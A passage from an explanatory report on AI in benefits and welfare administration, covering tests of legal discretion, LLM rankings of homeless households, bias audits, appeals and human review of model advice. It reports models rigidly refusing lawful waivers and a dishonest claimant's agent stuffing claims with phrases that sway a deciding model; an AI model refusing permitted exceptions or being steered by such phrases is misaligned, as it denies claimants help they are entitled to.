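A score of 1 means every miss was rigid, and −1 means every miss was ungrounded. GPT-5.6 scores (7 − 1) / 8, or 0.75, while Qwen scores (19 − 39) / 58, or about −0.34.

Adding a legal search system to Qwen reduced its ungrounded misses from 39 to 2, but its rigid misses rose from 19 to 23. Overall this was a large improvement, as the number of cases closest to the court rose from 70 to 103. But the rise in rigid misses suggests that search systems and checklists, which help a model find the law and notice missing facts, may do little to help it weigh the circumstances.

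The researchers' own system, JusticeAgent, is meant to supply some of that experience. Separate agents establish the facts for each element of the offence, and the agent that decides the case then receives notes on how courts have responded to similar circumstances. With this system, Qwen was closest to the court in 109 cases, with 12 rigid misses and 7 ungrounded ones. The notes explain only a little of the gain, since without them the rigid misses rose to 14 and the ungrounded ones to 9.

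GPT-5.6 matched the court's sentence exactly in 85 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 68 per cent, so being closest to the court did not mean always giving the same sentence. The cases came from recordings that courts and public agencies had released, so some models may have learned the outcomes in training, although the researchers changed the participants' names. The court's decisions may also have been too harsh or too lenient. Despite these reservations, the results make it hard to argue that the best current models cannot respond to circumstances at all.

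### A test with a hardship waiver

The same approach would work for benefits if the test included both claims where an official may make an exception and claims where the official may not. When an agency pays a claimant too much, it sometimes asks for the money back. These overpayments would suit the test well because many programmes let officials waive repayment if the claimant was not at fault and repaying would cause hardship.

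A tester could write 100 stories about claimants who would struggle to repay, and prepare three versions of each:

| Version | What the law provides | The claimant | Lawful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No power to waive | Not at fault | Refuse |
| B | The agency may waive for hardship | Not at fault | Judge the hardship |
| C | The agency may waive for hardship, unless the claimant was at fault | Hid a job | Refuse |

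Version B has no single correct answer, so the tester would need experienced adjudicators to decide the same claims. Suppose they waive repayment in 70 of the 100. A model that refuses all 300 claims makes no unlawful exceptions, but it denies waivers to about 70 people who would probably have received them. A model that waives the same 70 claims in every version matches the adjudicators on version B but makes 140 unlawful decisions in A and C. A good model would waive about 70 claims in version B, mostly the same ones as the adjudicators, and none in A or C.

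The welfare scenario in the exceptions study is closest to version A. A test made up only of such cases and scored against the public's answers would rank the model that makes 140 unlawful decisions above the one that makes none.

The tester should include the waiver in the statute but not mention it in the question, because claimants often don't know they can ask for one. The stories should range from mild hardship to severe, so the tester can check whether the model waives the rule more often as the hardship grows. Changing only the claimant's name in some stories would show whether the model grants waivers more readily to some groups than others.

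If a model failed by refusing everything, the fine-tuning results suggest a fairly easy remedy. Fifty explanations per scenario were enough to change GPT-4o a great deal, and an agency could collect that many from its adjudicators in a few days. The examples should include versions A and C, with the adjudicators' reasons for refusing, so that the model also learns when it may not waive the rule. Someone would first have to check the adjudicators' decisions for prejudice, since the model would learn that too.

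## Do models treat like cases alike?

A caseworker who gives one family the last place in transitional housing leaves another in a shelter, whereas waiving one claimant's overpayment takes nothing from the next. The caseworker ought to be able to explain the housing decision to both families. Asylum judges and disability examiners often decide similar cases differently from their colleagues, so an agency might hope that a model would at least rank applicants the same way every time.

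### Ranking households in St. Louis

In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel and colleagues tested this on the records of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people who sought help from homelessness services in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. Each household had answered a questionnaire about things such as where they slept most often and how long they had gone without stable housing. These answers were too sensitive to send to a company's servers, so the researchers ran two small models locally, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, both of which are now more than two years old.

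Models rank long lists unreliably, so the researchers asked for one choice at a time. The model read two households' answers and chose which household should get transitional housing. It compared about 40 per cent of the possible pairs, making some 97,000 choices for the families alone. Software then ranked the households by simulating a random walk that tended to move from each household to ones the model had preferred to it. The households the walk visited most often came first.

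The city had two official scores to compare with these rankings. The VI-SPDAT measures vulnerability by adding up points from the questionnaire, and the second score focuses on medical frailty. The researchers ran each model twice and calculated rank correlations, where 1 means identical orders, 0 means no relationship and −1 means reversed orders. Where the table gives two figures, there is one for each run.

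| Comparison | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, first run with second | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek, first run with second | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Llama with VI-SPDAT | −0.18, −0.19 | −0.07, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.16 |
| DeepSeek with VI-SPDAT | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.04 |
| Llama with frailty score | −0.01, 0.12 | 0.09, −0.01 | −0.02, −0.03 |
| DeepSeek with frailty score | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.12, 0.08 | 0.07, 0.03 |

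The first two rows count most against the models. Each family took part in about 280 comparisons per run, so a model with firm preferences would have produced nearly the same order twice. Instead, a family near the top of Llama's first list could be almost anywhere on its second. Some answers, such as sleeping in a car, seemed to raise a household's rank in one run and lower it in the other.

Pokharel and colleagues also report that the two models disagreed, although they give no correlation between the models' rankings. The table indirectly supports this, since Llama's rankings had a slight negative correlation with the VI-SPDAT and DeepSeek's had a slight positive one.

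The weak agreement with the official scores is harder to interpret. The prompt mentioned household need, but it did not explain the scores or tell the models to put the most vulnerable first, so a new employee with the same instructions might have departed from the scores too. The VI-SPDAT is also a questionable measure. Critics say it is biased against some groups, and *Understanding Data Usage when Making High-Stakes Frontline Decisions in Homelessness Services* (2025) describes experts' objections that it oversimplified clients' circumstances.

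The researchers then checked how well each ranking predicted which households caseworkers had chosen for intensive help, such as transitional housing. Each figure below is the chance that a household that received this help ranks above one that did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Ranking | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI-SPDAT | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Frailty score | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
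| Llama, two runs | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.52, 0.54 | 0.51, 0.53 |
| DeepSeek, two runs | 0.52, 0.51 | 0.51, 0.54 | 0.54, 0.51 |

For single adults, the VI-SPDAT predicted the caseworkers' choices best, but its margin of error overlaps with Llama's. For families and young people, nothing predicted the choices well. The choices depended partly on which places were free at the time, so a sensible ranking could still predict them badly. The second table is therefore weaker evidence against the models than the inconsistency of their own answers.

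The researchers didn't test any frontier models on the real records, but they asked eight other models, including GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, about ten published pairs of household profiles, ten times per pair. These models mostly repeated their answers, so the erratic rankings may be largely a fault of small models. But they favoured the household at greater risk in some pairs and the one more likely to do well in others.

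When given only forecasts of each household's risk of becoming homeless again, seven of the eight models consistently favoured the household with the lower risk. Homelessness services are supposed to put the most vulnerable first, so an agency that used one of these seven models without further instructions could have consistently ranked households in the wrong order.

### Stable rankings and coherent ones

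In *Can LLMs Rank?*, the same team (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) returned to the St. Louis records a year later and added 500 emergency-department patients. They tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and a newer 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They measured whether a model produced the same ranking twice and, separately, whether its choices within one run were consistent with each other.

A model might prefer family A to family B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking can respect all three choices, so each family's position depends on how the software happens to break the circle. The researchers counted these circular triples:

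coherence = 1 − circular triples / largest possible number of circular triples

With many households, at most about a quarter of all triples can be circular, and coin tosses would produce the same share on average. If 5 per cent are circular, coherence is about 0.8.

Llama was the most coherent model on all four sets of records but never the most stable between runs. Qwen was the most stable on all four and the least coherent on three. An agency that checked only one of these properties could easily choose a model that did poorly on the other.

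An agency can check coherence with little effort by picking 30 households and having the model compare all 435 pairs. If many of the choices are circular, collecting more of them will not make the model's judgements consistent. If the choices are coherent but the full ranking still changes between runs, more comparisons should help stabilise it.

Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that these measures cannot detect a bias that a model applies consistently. A model that ranked households alphabetically would score perfectly on both. Nobody seems to have published a frontier model's ranking of real homeless households, so it is unclear how much of the instability remains in frontier models.

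### Changing only the name

Researchers can look for consistent bias by changing a detail that should not matter and seeing whether the decision changes, as in the Florida experiment with case managers. The recent test closest to benefits work is about charitable aid. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) gave 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, requests for help with rent, medical bills or education. The names suggested that the applicant was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and male or female.

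The biases were all very small, and their direction depended on whether models rated requests one at a time or ranked several together. In ratings from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In rankings, Asian claimants came 0.067 places below white claimants. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 places below, which could be due to chance, and Black claimants were level with white claimants.

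Models also had to divide $10,000 between claimants. When the requests differed only in the claimants' names, nearly every model split the money equally, and the average gap between white claimants and the other groups was $36. When the requests also described different circumstances, which disguised the test, the average gap was $121, or about 5 per cent of the $2,500 that each of four people would get from an equal split. Some of the increase may be noise, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction, and chance differences are larger when the requests vary more.

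The reason for a person's hardship mattered much more than their name. People who had lost income through no fault of their own received $469 more than people who had made a bad choice. Those who blamed something stigmatised, such as drinking, received $691 less than people who had made a bad choice. Adding that they had begun to recover raised the amount by $795.

Blame matters under some benefits law, such as the law on unemployment insurance, but not under an income test for food assistance. A model that penalised an applicant for drinking when applying that income test would be treating like cases differently, and an evaluation that changed only names would miss it.

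Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether Lukk's reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and two open models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In shortlisting for jobs, Black applicants' success rate was 0.2 percentage points lower than white applicants', with a margin of error from 0.5 lower to 0.2 higher.

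A null result could mean that a test is too weak, so the researchers planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to see if their method would detect them. It reliably found the larger ones but not those as small as Lukk's. With more data, they could rule out a penalty of Lukk's size in hiring rankings, but not in lending or triage. Being listed first raised an applicant by 0.11 places, at least as much as any group gained or lost. An agency can deal with this by shuffling the list and asking the model again.

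These differences are much smaller than the gap of 22 percentage points between Black and white clients in Florida, but that gap appeared only when the file mentioned an earlier sanction. Lukk's main results average over blameless and stigmatised claimants, so a similar pattern might not show up in them. A benefits agency should test the effect of names in files that also contain damaging facts, such as a past overpayment or a missed appointment.

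*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) gave Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini identical neurological symptoms for male and female patients, and the models treated the men's symptoms as more urgent. The largest effects exceeded a Cohen's h of 2.2, roughly the difference between sending 5 per cent of one group to hospital and 94 per cent of the other.

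The apparent reason was that models tended to diagnose young women with a build-up of pressure around the brain, which is more common among them. That condition can cause permanent blindness and needs urgent attention too. Its higher rate in young women justified suspecting it, but not treating it as less urgent. This may explain some of the conflict with the null results, since sex can be medical evidence in a way that a name on a loan application is not. A model reading disability claims could make the same mistake.

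Bias can also enter before anyone makes a decision, when a model summarises the case notes. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) made male and female versions of notes on the care needs of 617 older people in London and had models summarise them. Llama 3's summaries showed no difference by gender. Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly and more often played down women's needs. Both models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. It still shows why an agency should test summaries as well as determinations, since a caseworker who reads only the summary might never learn how serious a woman's condition is.

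Removing names from files would not solve this. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which dialect alone led models to make racist decisions, and other work in which models could identify people's demographic groups from résumés without names. Claimants often describe events in their own words, so how they write may matter more than their names. The large recent audits by Lukk and by Vohra and Ravikiran tested only names.

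### When the same model hears the appeal

Inconsistency has one advantage, which is that a person who gets a bad decision may do better next time. Suppose each reviewer wrongly denies 20 per cent of eligible people, everyone who is denied appeals, and the second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first's. Then

share still denied = first error rate × chance that the appeal repeats the error

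which is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. If the same model hears the appeal and repeats all its errors, the figure is 0.2 × 1, or 20 per cent. The appeal has achieved nothing.

Fewer people appeal in practice. If only half of those wrongly denied do so, the independent reviewer leaves 12 per cent without benefits and the repeated model still leaves 20. The repeated model might do better if the claimant brings new evidence, such as the email objecting to a pay cut. The calculation fits best where the file is complete and the model has misread the law.

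Independent review has a drawback too, because it gives ineligible people a second chance of being wrongly approved. If each reviewer wrongly approves 10 per cent of ineligible people, and everyone refused appeals, 19 per cent of ineligible people end up with benefits. If a single model makes the same decision on appeal, the figure stays at 10 per cent.

Using another company's model for appeals may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors overlapped, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that the models' errors are far from independent,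 although the 60 per cent figure can't be used in the formula above because a determination has only two possible answers.

Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves, partly because they accepted mistakes they would have made too. A model that reviews appeals could uphold a mistaken denial for the same reason.

The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman (2022) worry about one system making such mistakes everywhere. As *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) summarises their account, an arbitrary hiring decision is not in itself a legal or moral wrong. An applicant turned down for a silly reason can try the next employer. The wrong arises when a whole sector uses the same system, because the same silly reason then shuts the applicant out everywhere. Creel and Hellman call such a system an "algorithmic leviathan".

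A claimant can usually turn to only one benefits agency. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) makes this point about immigration, where a country deliberately has no rival decision-makers. A Colorado worker cannot take an unemployment claim to a competing office, so any variety in judgment has to come from different officials within the system. That variety disappears if one model replaces both the adjudicators and the appeal officers.

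Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that this concern is exaggerated. If 90 employers have one job each and 100 people apply, ten people will be left without work whether or not the employers share an algorithm. The person ranked second on a shared list will still be hired by the second employer.

This reply works fairly well for transitional housing, where the number of places is fixed, but not for unemployment insurance, which pays everyone who qualifies. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if everyone above a fixed score gets a job, more people succeed when different algorithms judge them, but they object that this assumes there are extra jobs. When a programme has no fixed number of places, approving one more eligible person takes nothing from another claimant.

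Their other reply, which applies to both kinds of programme, is that bias is easier to detect and remove when a single algorithm makes every decision, because investigators have only one ranking to examine. If Colorado discovered that its model misread the provision on pay cuts, it could correct the instructions and rerun every affected claim in a day. With thirty adjudicators, someone would have to reopen the files one by one.

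But someone has to find a uniform error before it can be fixed. Michigan's software was also uniform, and its bad test for fraud stayed in use for almost two years. An agency that wants the benefit of uniformity should keep sending a random sample of denials to people who have not seen the model's answer. It also needs a way to find and repay claimants who never appealed.

### Claims written for the model

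Claimants can use models too. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for "agentic flooding", their term for surges in the number or complexity of requests that officials or other credible sources attributed to AI. They started with 2,288 government services in 12 countries and found 84 cases that met their criteria, nine of them in benefits and social protection.

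Caseloads at some German social courts, which hear benefits disputes, rose by 55 per cent in 2025, and the courts largely blamed AI-generated claims. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. In Brazil, people tried to get temporary disability benefits with medical certificates forged using AI. Most cases were less dramatic and usually involved ordinary people who had a model write the text and submitted it themselves.

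This is reasonable evidence that AI is increasing the volume and length of claims, although Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claim and some of the surges began before ChatGPT. It does not show that the claims succeed more often, and the study notes that there is no evidence that claimants' chances in the German courts have improved. Some of the extra claims may come from people who were already entitled to help but could not manage the paperwork.

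Indirect evidence suggests that well-written claims could sway a model. In Lukk's test, a few words about recovery were worth $795. Recovery may be relevant, and an honest agent that reminds a claimant to mention it is doing what a good nonprofit caseworker would do, but a dishonest agent could add the same words to every claim. This would pay especially well if a single model decided all the claims, because a phrase that worked once would probably work again, whereas thirty adjudicators might each respond to it differently.

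Even honest claimants' agents could lead to like cases being treated differently. Of two workers with the same pay cut, one might write two lines on a phone while the other's agent addresses every factor in Colorado's statute. The second worker has the better chance if the model decides only from what it receives. Most of that advantage disappears if the model follows up with the first worker about gaps in the claim, so good fact-finding also protects against this kind of unfairness.

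Governments can deter excess claims quickly with fees or in-person appointments, but Schmitz and colleagues warn that these measures harm poorer and more vulnerable people most. They see more promise in structured forms and identity checks, though these take longer to introduce. Colorado could ask every claimant the same short questions about what the employer said, how the worker replied and what happened to colleagues. That would leave less room for a 4,000-page letter, but an agent can invent short answers as easily as long ones, so the agency would still have to check the answers with the employer.

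## Does a caseworker who reviews the model's answer still exercise the discretion?

An agency that doesn't trust a model to decide claims can have it prepare them and leave the decision to a caseworker. States usually describe their use of AI this way. The caseworker then formally makes the decision, but exercises little judgement if they approve whatever the model suggests.

### What agencies use AI for in late 2026

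In March, a Michigan health department official told state senators that a new AI tool was helping staff review SNAP cases line by line before benefits were paid (Michigan Advance, *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*, 2026). The tool, MiCARA, combines AI with rules-based indicators. In three months it carried out 17,500 reviews and found $150,000 in potential payment errors, or about $9 a case, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* in Newsweek. Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool flags correct cases. The ACLU of Michigan, a civil rights organisation, has requested records about MiCARA (Michigan Public, *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*, 2026).

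Nevada spent about $1 million on a system from the software company SAS that gives each SNAP case a risk score, so staff can start with the cases most likely to contain mistakes. West Virginia bought the same system for nearly $900,000 and expects it to be fully running by early 2027. Florida's legislature approved $4 million for similar technology. A risk score doesn't require a language model, but it raises the same question about what the human reviewer contributes.

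Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* reports that New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini on how people submit information when they start an unemployment claim, and that some states have chatbots that answer questions about Medicaid eligibility. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026) describes an AI agent that fills in benefit applications, which social workers in California have piloted. Nava, a public benefit corporation, built it with the nonprofit Amplifi. Colorado has tested its question-drafting tool only on old claims.

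These systems take over different amounts of the work:

| What the system does | Example | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Collects information | New Hampshire's unemployment claims | Weigh the information and decide |
| Summarises | A Nava prototype that condenses notes of calls with clients | Decide what to do next |
| Flags | SNAP in Michigan and Nevada | Check the flagged case and decide |
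| Recommends | Nava's chatbot for nonprofit caseworkers | Accept or reject the answer |
| Decides | The planned last stage of a prescription pilot in Utah | Check a sample afterwards |

No state appears to let AI make SNAP or unemployment determinations alone. Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia describe their systems as help for caseworkers, and a Michigan spokesperson said the eligibility specialist remains responsible for every decision.

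### Why states want fewer payment errors

The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. Under the July 2025 law, most states with payment error rates of 6 per cent or more will have to pay 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the cost from October 2027, depending on their rate. Blake cites a Brookings Institution estimate that 35 states would have to pay if their 2025 rates applied.

Michigan's programme cost over $3 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the *Food Stamp Oversight Report* (2026), so each step of 5 per cent would be worth about $150 million a year. A $1 million tool would pay for itself on average if it had a 1 in 150 chance of saving the state one step for one year. This helps explain why states are spending millions on systems that Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) calls "untested".

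The state's error rate leaves out people the state wrongly refuses. If a flag leads a caseworker to demand another payslip and an eligible family gives up, the rate does not rise. Wrongful refusals may be common. Magesh and colleagues cite a federal figure that 44 per cent of SNAP denials are incorrect, though that figure includes errors of procedure as well as errors about the case itself.

Flags can also be wrong much more often than a system's accuracy suggests. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases contain an error, and a tool flags 80 of those along with 15 per cent of the correct cases. The tool then wrongly flags 135 cases, so almost two-thirds of the families who face extra checks have no error in their case. This hypothetical example shows why Michigan's undisclosed rate of false flags matters. Nevada says its system has not caused any wrongful denials or delays.

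### Wrong advice followed and right advice ignored

All of these arrangements rely on caseworkers to reject bad advice and accept good advice. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested whether they can. Between May and July 2025, 125 nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP in California. The questions were based on the kinds of mistakes auditors find in real cases, and two experts confirmed each answer.

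A control group of 31 people saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each one. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote the suggestions in advance, and the researchers chose how many wrong ones each person would see. The chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53 per cent for some people to 100 per cent for others, with eight levels in between.

The control group got 49 per cent of the questions right. People with the least accurate chatbots (53 to 73 per cent) scored 57 per cent, and people with the most accurate (96 to 100 per cent) scored 76 per cent. So even poor suggestions helped on average. But people with the most accurate chatbots could have scored at least 96 per cent by accepting every suggestion, so leaving the final choice to a person lowered the score by about 20 points.

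The researchers examined the effect of a single suggestion on the 35 questions for which they had a plausible wrong answer from a model. The last column of this table, calculated from their figures, shows how accurate a chatbot must be before it helps more than it harms.

| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
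| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

The calculation uses

accuracy with advice = a × accuracy after right advice + (1 − a) × accuracy after wrong advice

where a is the share of suggestions that are right. On easy questions, a has to exceed 0.81 before the result passes the 75 per cent that people managed alone.

Wrong advice did the most harm on the easy questions, where it cut accuracy from 75 to 30 per cent, a drop that Gosciak and colleagues describe as about two-thirds. There were only four such questions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. An agency could reduce this harm by offering suggestions only on subjects that its staff find difficult, though it would have to work out which those are.

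People also made the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice. On hard questions, they scored only 65 per cent even when their chatbot was always right. Once the chatbot was about 80 per cent accurate, better suggestions did little to improve people's answers, an effect the researchers call the "AI underreliance plateau".

Both failures seem to have happened because people could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. They reported following about 70 per cent of suggestions, and the chatbot's quality made no significant difference to how often they agreed with it. Years of experience were only weakly related to better scores. This is a serious problem for any agency that relies on review, because a reviewer who accepts the same share of answers regardless of their quality is not really checking them.

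Real reviewers might do better, because the researchers asked participants not to look anything up. A caseworker with the policy manual open could check a doubtful suggestion, especially if it quoted the relevant passage. Gosciak and colleagues are studying whether such citations help. But reviewers in a busy office may not have time to check. In the experiment, 37 per cent of participants failed an attention check, and the researchers kept their answers partly because real caseworkers are distracted too.

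Nava's own chatbot scored 85 per cent on the study's multiple-choice questions and 76 per cent without answer options, but the nonprofit caseworkers who had access to it often didn't ask it anything. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot with 61 people at six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65 per cent used the chatbot, sending 14 questions each on average, and use declined over time. Nava PBC reports that some felt they already knew the answer, some feared that the rules were out of date and some preferred official websites. Caseworkers who are confident but wrong are unlikely to consult a tool that they have to open themselves.

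### A test of discretion itself

The experiment does not show what happens to discretion, because nonprofit caseworkers advise applicants but do not decide their cases, and every question had one right answer. An adjudicator who reads a draft that calls a pay cut "unreasonable" cannot confirm that judgment in a manual. The adjudicator might then be more willing to rely on their own view, since nobody can prove it wrong, or more willing to accept the draft, since they have no clear ground for rejecting it.

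An agency could test whether reviewers still exercise discretion by giving two groups of adjudicators the same 100 pay-cut claims, all with complete facts. One group would get model-written drafts that argue for the worker, and the other would get drafts that argue for the employer. If the first group paid 70 of the claims and the second paid 40, the draft would have decided the result in at least 30 claims, even though adjudicators signed every determination.

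Some influence is legitimate, because a good argument should change people's minds, and a senior colleague's memo would also change them. The test would be more informative with a third group that saw the best case for each side, as the critics of ambiguity collapse recommend. If that group paid 55 claims, both one-sided drafts would have moved adjudicators away from the conclusion that others reached after seeing both arguments.

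### Reviewing questions instead of answers

In Colorado, where the model drafted questions but did not make the determination, adjudicators usually edited its drafts rather than deferring to it. Magesh and colleagues compared each draft with the questionnaire the adjudicator submitted, and found that adjudicators sent the draft unchanged only 22 per cent of the time and discarded it entirely only 1 per cent of the time. The quality reviewers clearly preferred the edited versions, so the changes were improvements.

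The tool also seems to have helped the people who most needed help. Two adjudicators said it often suggested topics they would have missed. With it, they asked an average of 1.1 more questions per claim, and the quality reviewers strongly preferred the resulting questionnaires to the ones the two had written without it. Their unaided questionnaires had been worse than their colleagues', but the difference disappeared when they used the tool. Two people is a very small sample, but if the result holds up, such help would make claimants' treatment depend less on who handles the file.

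One worry was that making questions easier to draft would lead adjudicators to send unnecessary ones. They followed up equally often with and without the tool, but the average questionnaire grew from 3.8 questions to 4.3 when they used it.

Colorado's adjudicators may have done better than the nonprofit caseworkers partly because they knew the subject well and had no backlog to clear. The task probably mattered too, since an adjudicator can tell that a proposed question is irrelevant by reading the claim, but needs to know the law to tell that a proposed answer is wrong. A poor question also does limited damage because the adjudicator has not yet decided anything.

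This is an argument for systems that, like SPEC, list missing facts without proposing a result. Whoever reads the list still has to obtain the facts and judge whether the cut was unreasonable. A list can also steer them, because they may not look for facts it leaves out.

### What the reviewer never sees

Reviewers who can reject a model's recommendation still can't object to an omission they don't know about. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) studies a task where a reviewer could easily miss an omission. The researchers worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency, which was concerned that some families stayed involved with it for too long. In the first month, a caseworker and the family agree on a plan with goals, such as a father learning to control his anger. The caseworker then writes a note about every visit,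 call and email, and the average family has 73 notes by the end.

The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that could run on their own machines, to check whether each note showed work on one of the plan's goals. One researcher also labelled 6,031 notes from 100 families by hand, consulting colleagues at the agency about the unclear ones.

The model missed between 13 and 15 per cent of the relevant notes. If half of an average family's notes are relevant, a supervisor who read only the model's selection would miss about five relevant notes. One missed note recorded a client's hospital stay under a "Form 1", which the model did not connect with the plan's goal on mental health. The model also selected 27 per cent of the irrelevant notes in the shortest cases and 47 per cent in cases that lasted eight months to a year. Its agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's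 kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), fell from 0.60 in the shortest cases to 0.40 in those longer ones.

A newer model would probably recognise "Form 1". Moon and colleagues found two further problems that a better model might not solve. One family's plan called for a professional mediator to settle a custody dispute, but the parents fought so much that the caseworker reluctantly mediated, although it was not part of the job. Managers might regard notes about this as irrelevant to the plan, while frontline staff might regard them as part of carrying it out. Even people at the agency had to discuss such notes before they could label them.

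The second problem was that plans went out of date. In the longest cases, fewer and fewer notes concerned the original goals because new troubles had become more pressing. For example, a plan might aim for a parent to have positive contact with a child, and then a court puts the parent under house arrest. Even if the model correctly selected every note relevant to the plan, someone who read only those notes would learn that contact had stopped but might not learn about the house arrest, the most important event in the case.

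So choosing what a reviewer sees is a use of discretion. It requires a view of what matters, and a reviewer who relies on the selection accepts that view, usually without examining it. A summary of the Colorado claim might give the size of the pay cut, the local wage range and the firm's losses, but leave out the email in which the worker complained. An adjudicator who trusted the summary would refuse the claim because the worker appeared not to have objected, and the reasoning would look sound. Flagging cases has a similar effect on a whole caseload. If a score directs staff to likely overpayments, they have less time for families who are paid too little.

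Caseworkers have always chosen what to write down, and supervisors have relied on their notes. Moon and colleagues also did not ask anyone to decide a case from the model's selection, so their study shows what a reviewer could miss but not how often decisions would change. An agency could measure that by giving some reviewers the summary and others the whole file, then comparing their decisions. In the meantime, it could keep the full file one click away and have the system list the documents the summary does not use.

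### Ways to arrange the review

The simplest design is for a caseworker to sign off every case, but the evidence for it is mixed. In the chatbot experiment, people with advice did better than people without it, though they still accepted many wrong answers. Michigan's fraud system was often wrong even when employees took part. Reviewers also need to understand what they are reviewing. Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care for disabled people, and the lawyer who sued over it told Axios that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how it worked.

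How often caseworkers agree with the model doesn't show how carefully they review its drafts, because a rate of 95 per cent could mean that the model is excellent or that nobody is reading. To find out which, an agency could plant a few wrong drafts among the real ones, as Gosciak and colleagues did, and count how many the caseworkers catch. It could also have caseworkers record their own view before they see the model's answer, which protects their judgement but saves much less time.

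An agency could instead review only denials, where mistakes hurt claimants most. If a model refused 300 of 1,000 claims, caseworkers would have 70 per cent fewer files to read and could spend longer on each. They would not catch wrongful approvals, and they would miss people who receive less than they should unless the agency counted a reduced payment as a partial denial. The agency would also have to review cases that close because a document is missing. Otherwise, no caseworker would see the claims of the families who gave up after an extra request for a payslip.

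Checking a random sample of determinations is a good way to measure a system but poor protection for individuals. If reviewers check one determination in ten, a person with a wrong result has only a 10 per cent chance that a reviewer will notice. Federal and state teams already audit a random selection of unemployment determinations every quarter. If 5 per cent of a model's determinations were wrong, a reliable check of 100 would almost certainly find at least one error. If 1 per cent were wrong, there would be a 37 per cent chance of finding no errors, and in a programme with a million claims that error rate would affect 10,000 people. A small sample is therefore enough to reveal a disaster like Michigan's but not a problem confined to one unusual kind of claim.

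Utah is combining several of these designs in medicine. Under a pilot that began in 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic* (2026) sets out three phases:

1. A doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. A doctor reviews each renewal soon after the system has issued it.
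3. The system renews prescriptions and doctors check a random sample.

In Utah's prescription renewal pilot, the AI system may not start new prescriptions, change treatment or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complex or conflicting cases to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can always ask for a human review. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that doctors check renewals for the first 250 patients in advance and for the next 1,000 afterwards. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a stricter version, with 250 renewals for each class of drug, and puts the sample in the final phase at about 10 per cent. The pilot moves to the next phase only if the system has been safe so far.

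In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board called for the pilot program to be suspended. The state refused, pointing out that doctors were still approving every renewal. That answered the immediate concern about safety, but the program's later phases remove the doctor from most decisions.

The available results come from the first phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one looked at the case. Overall, at least one doctor approved 97 per cent of the recommended renewals, so the second doctor approved about two-thirds of those the first had held back. The sample was small, and as with any agreement rate, the doctors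 may have been too ready to accept the recommendations they were reviewing.

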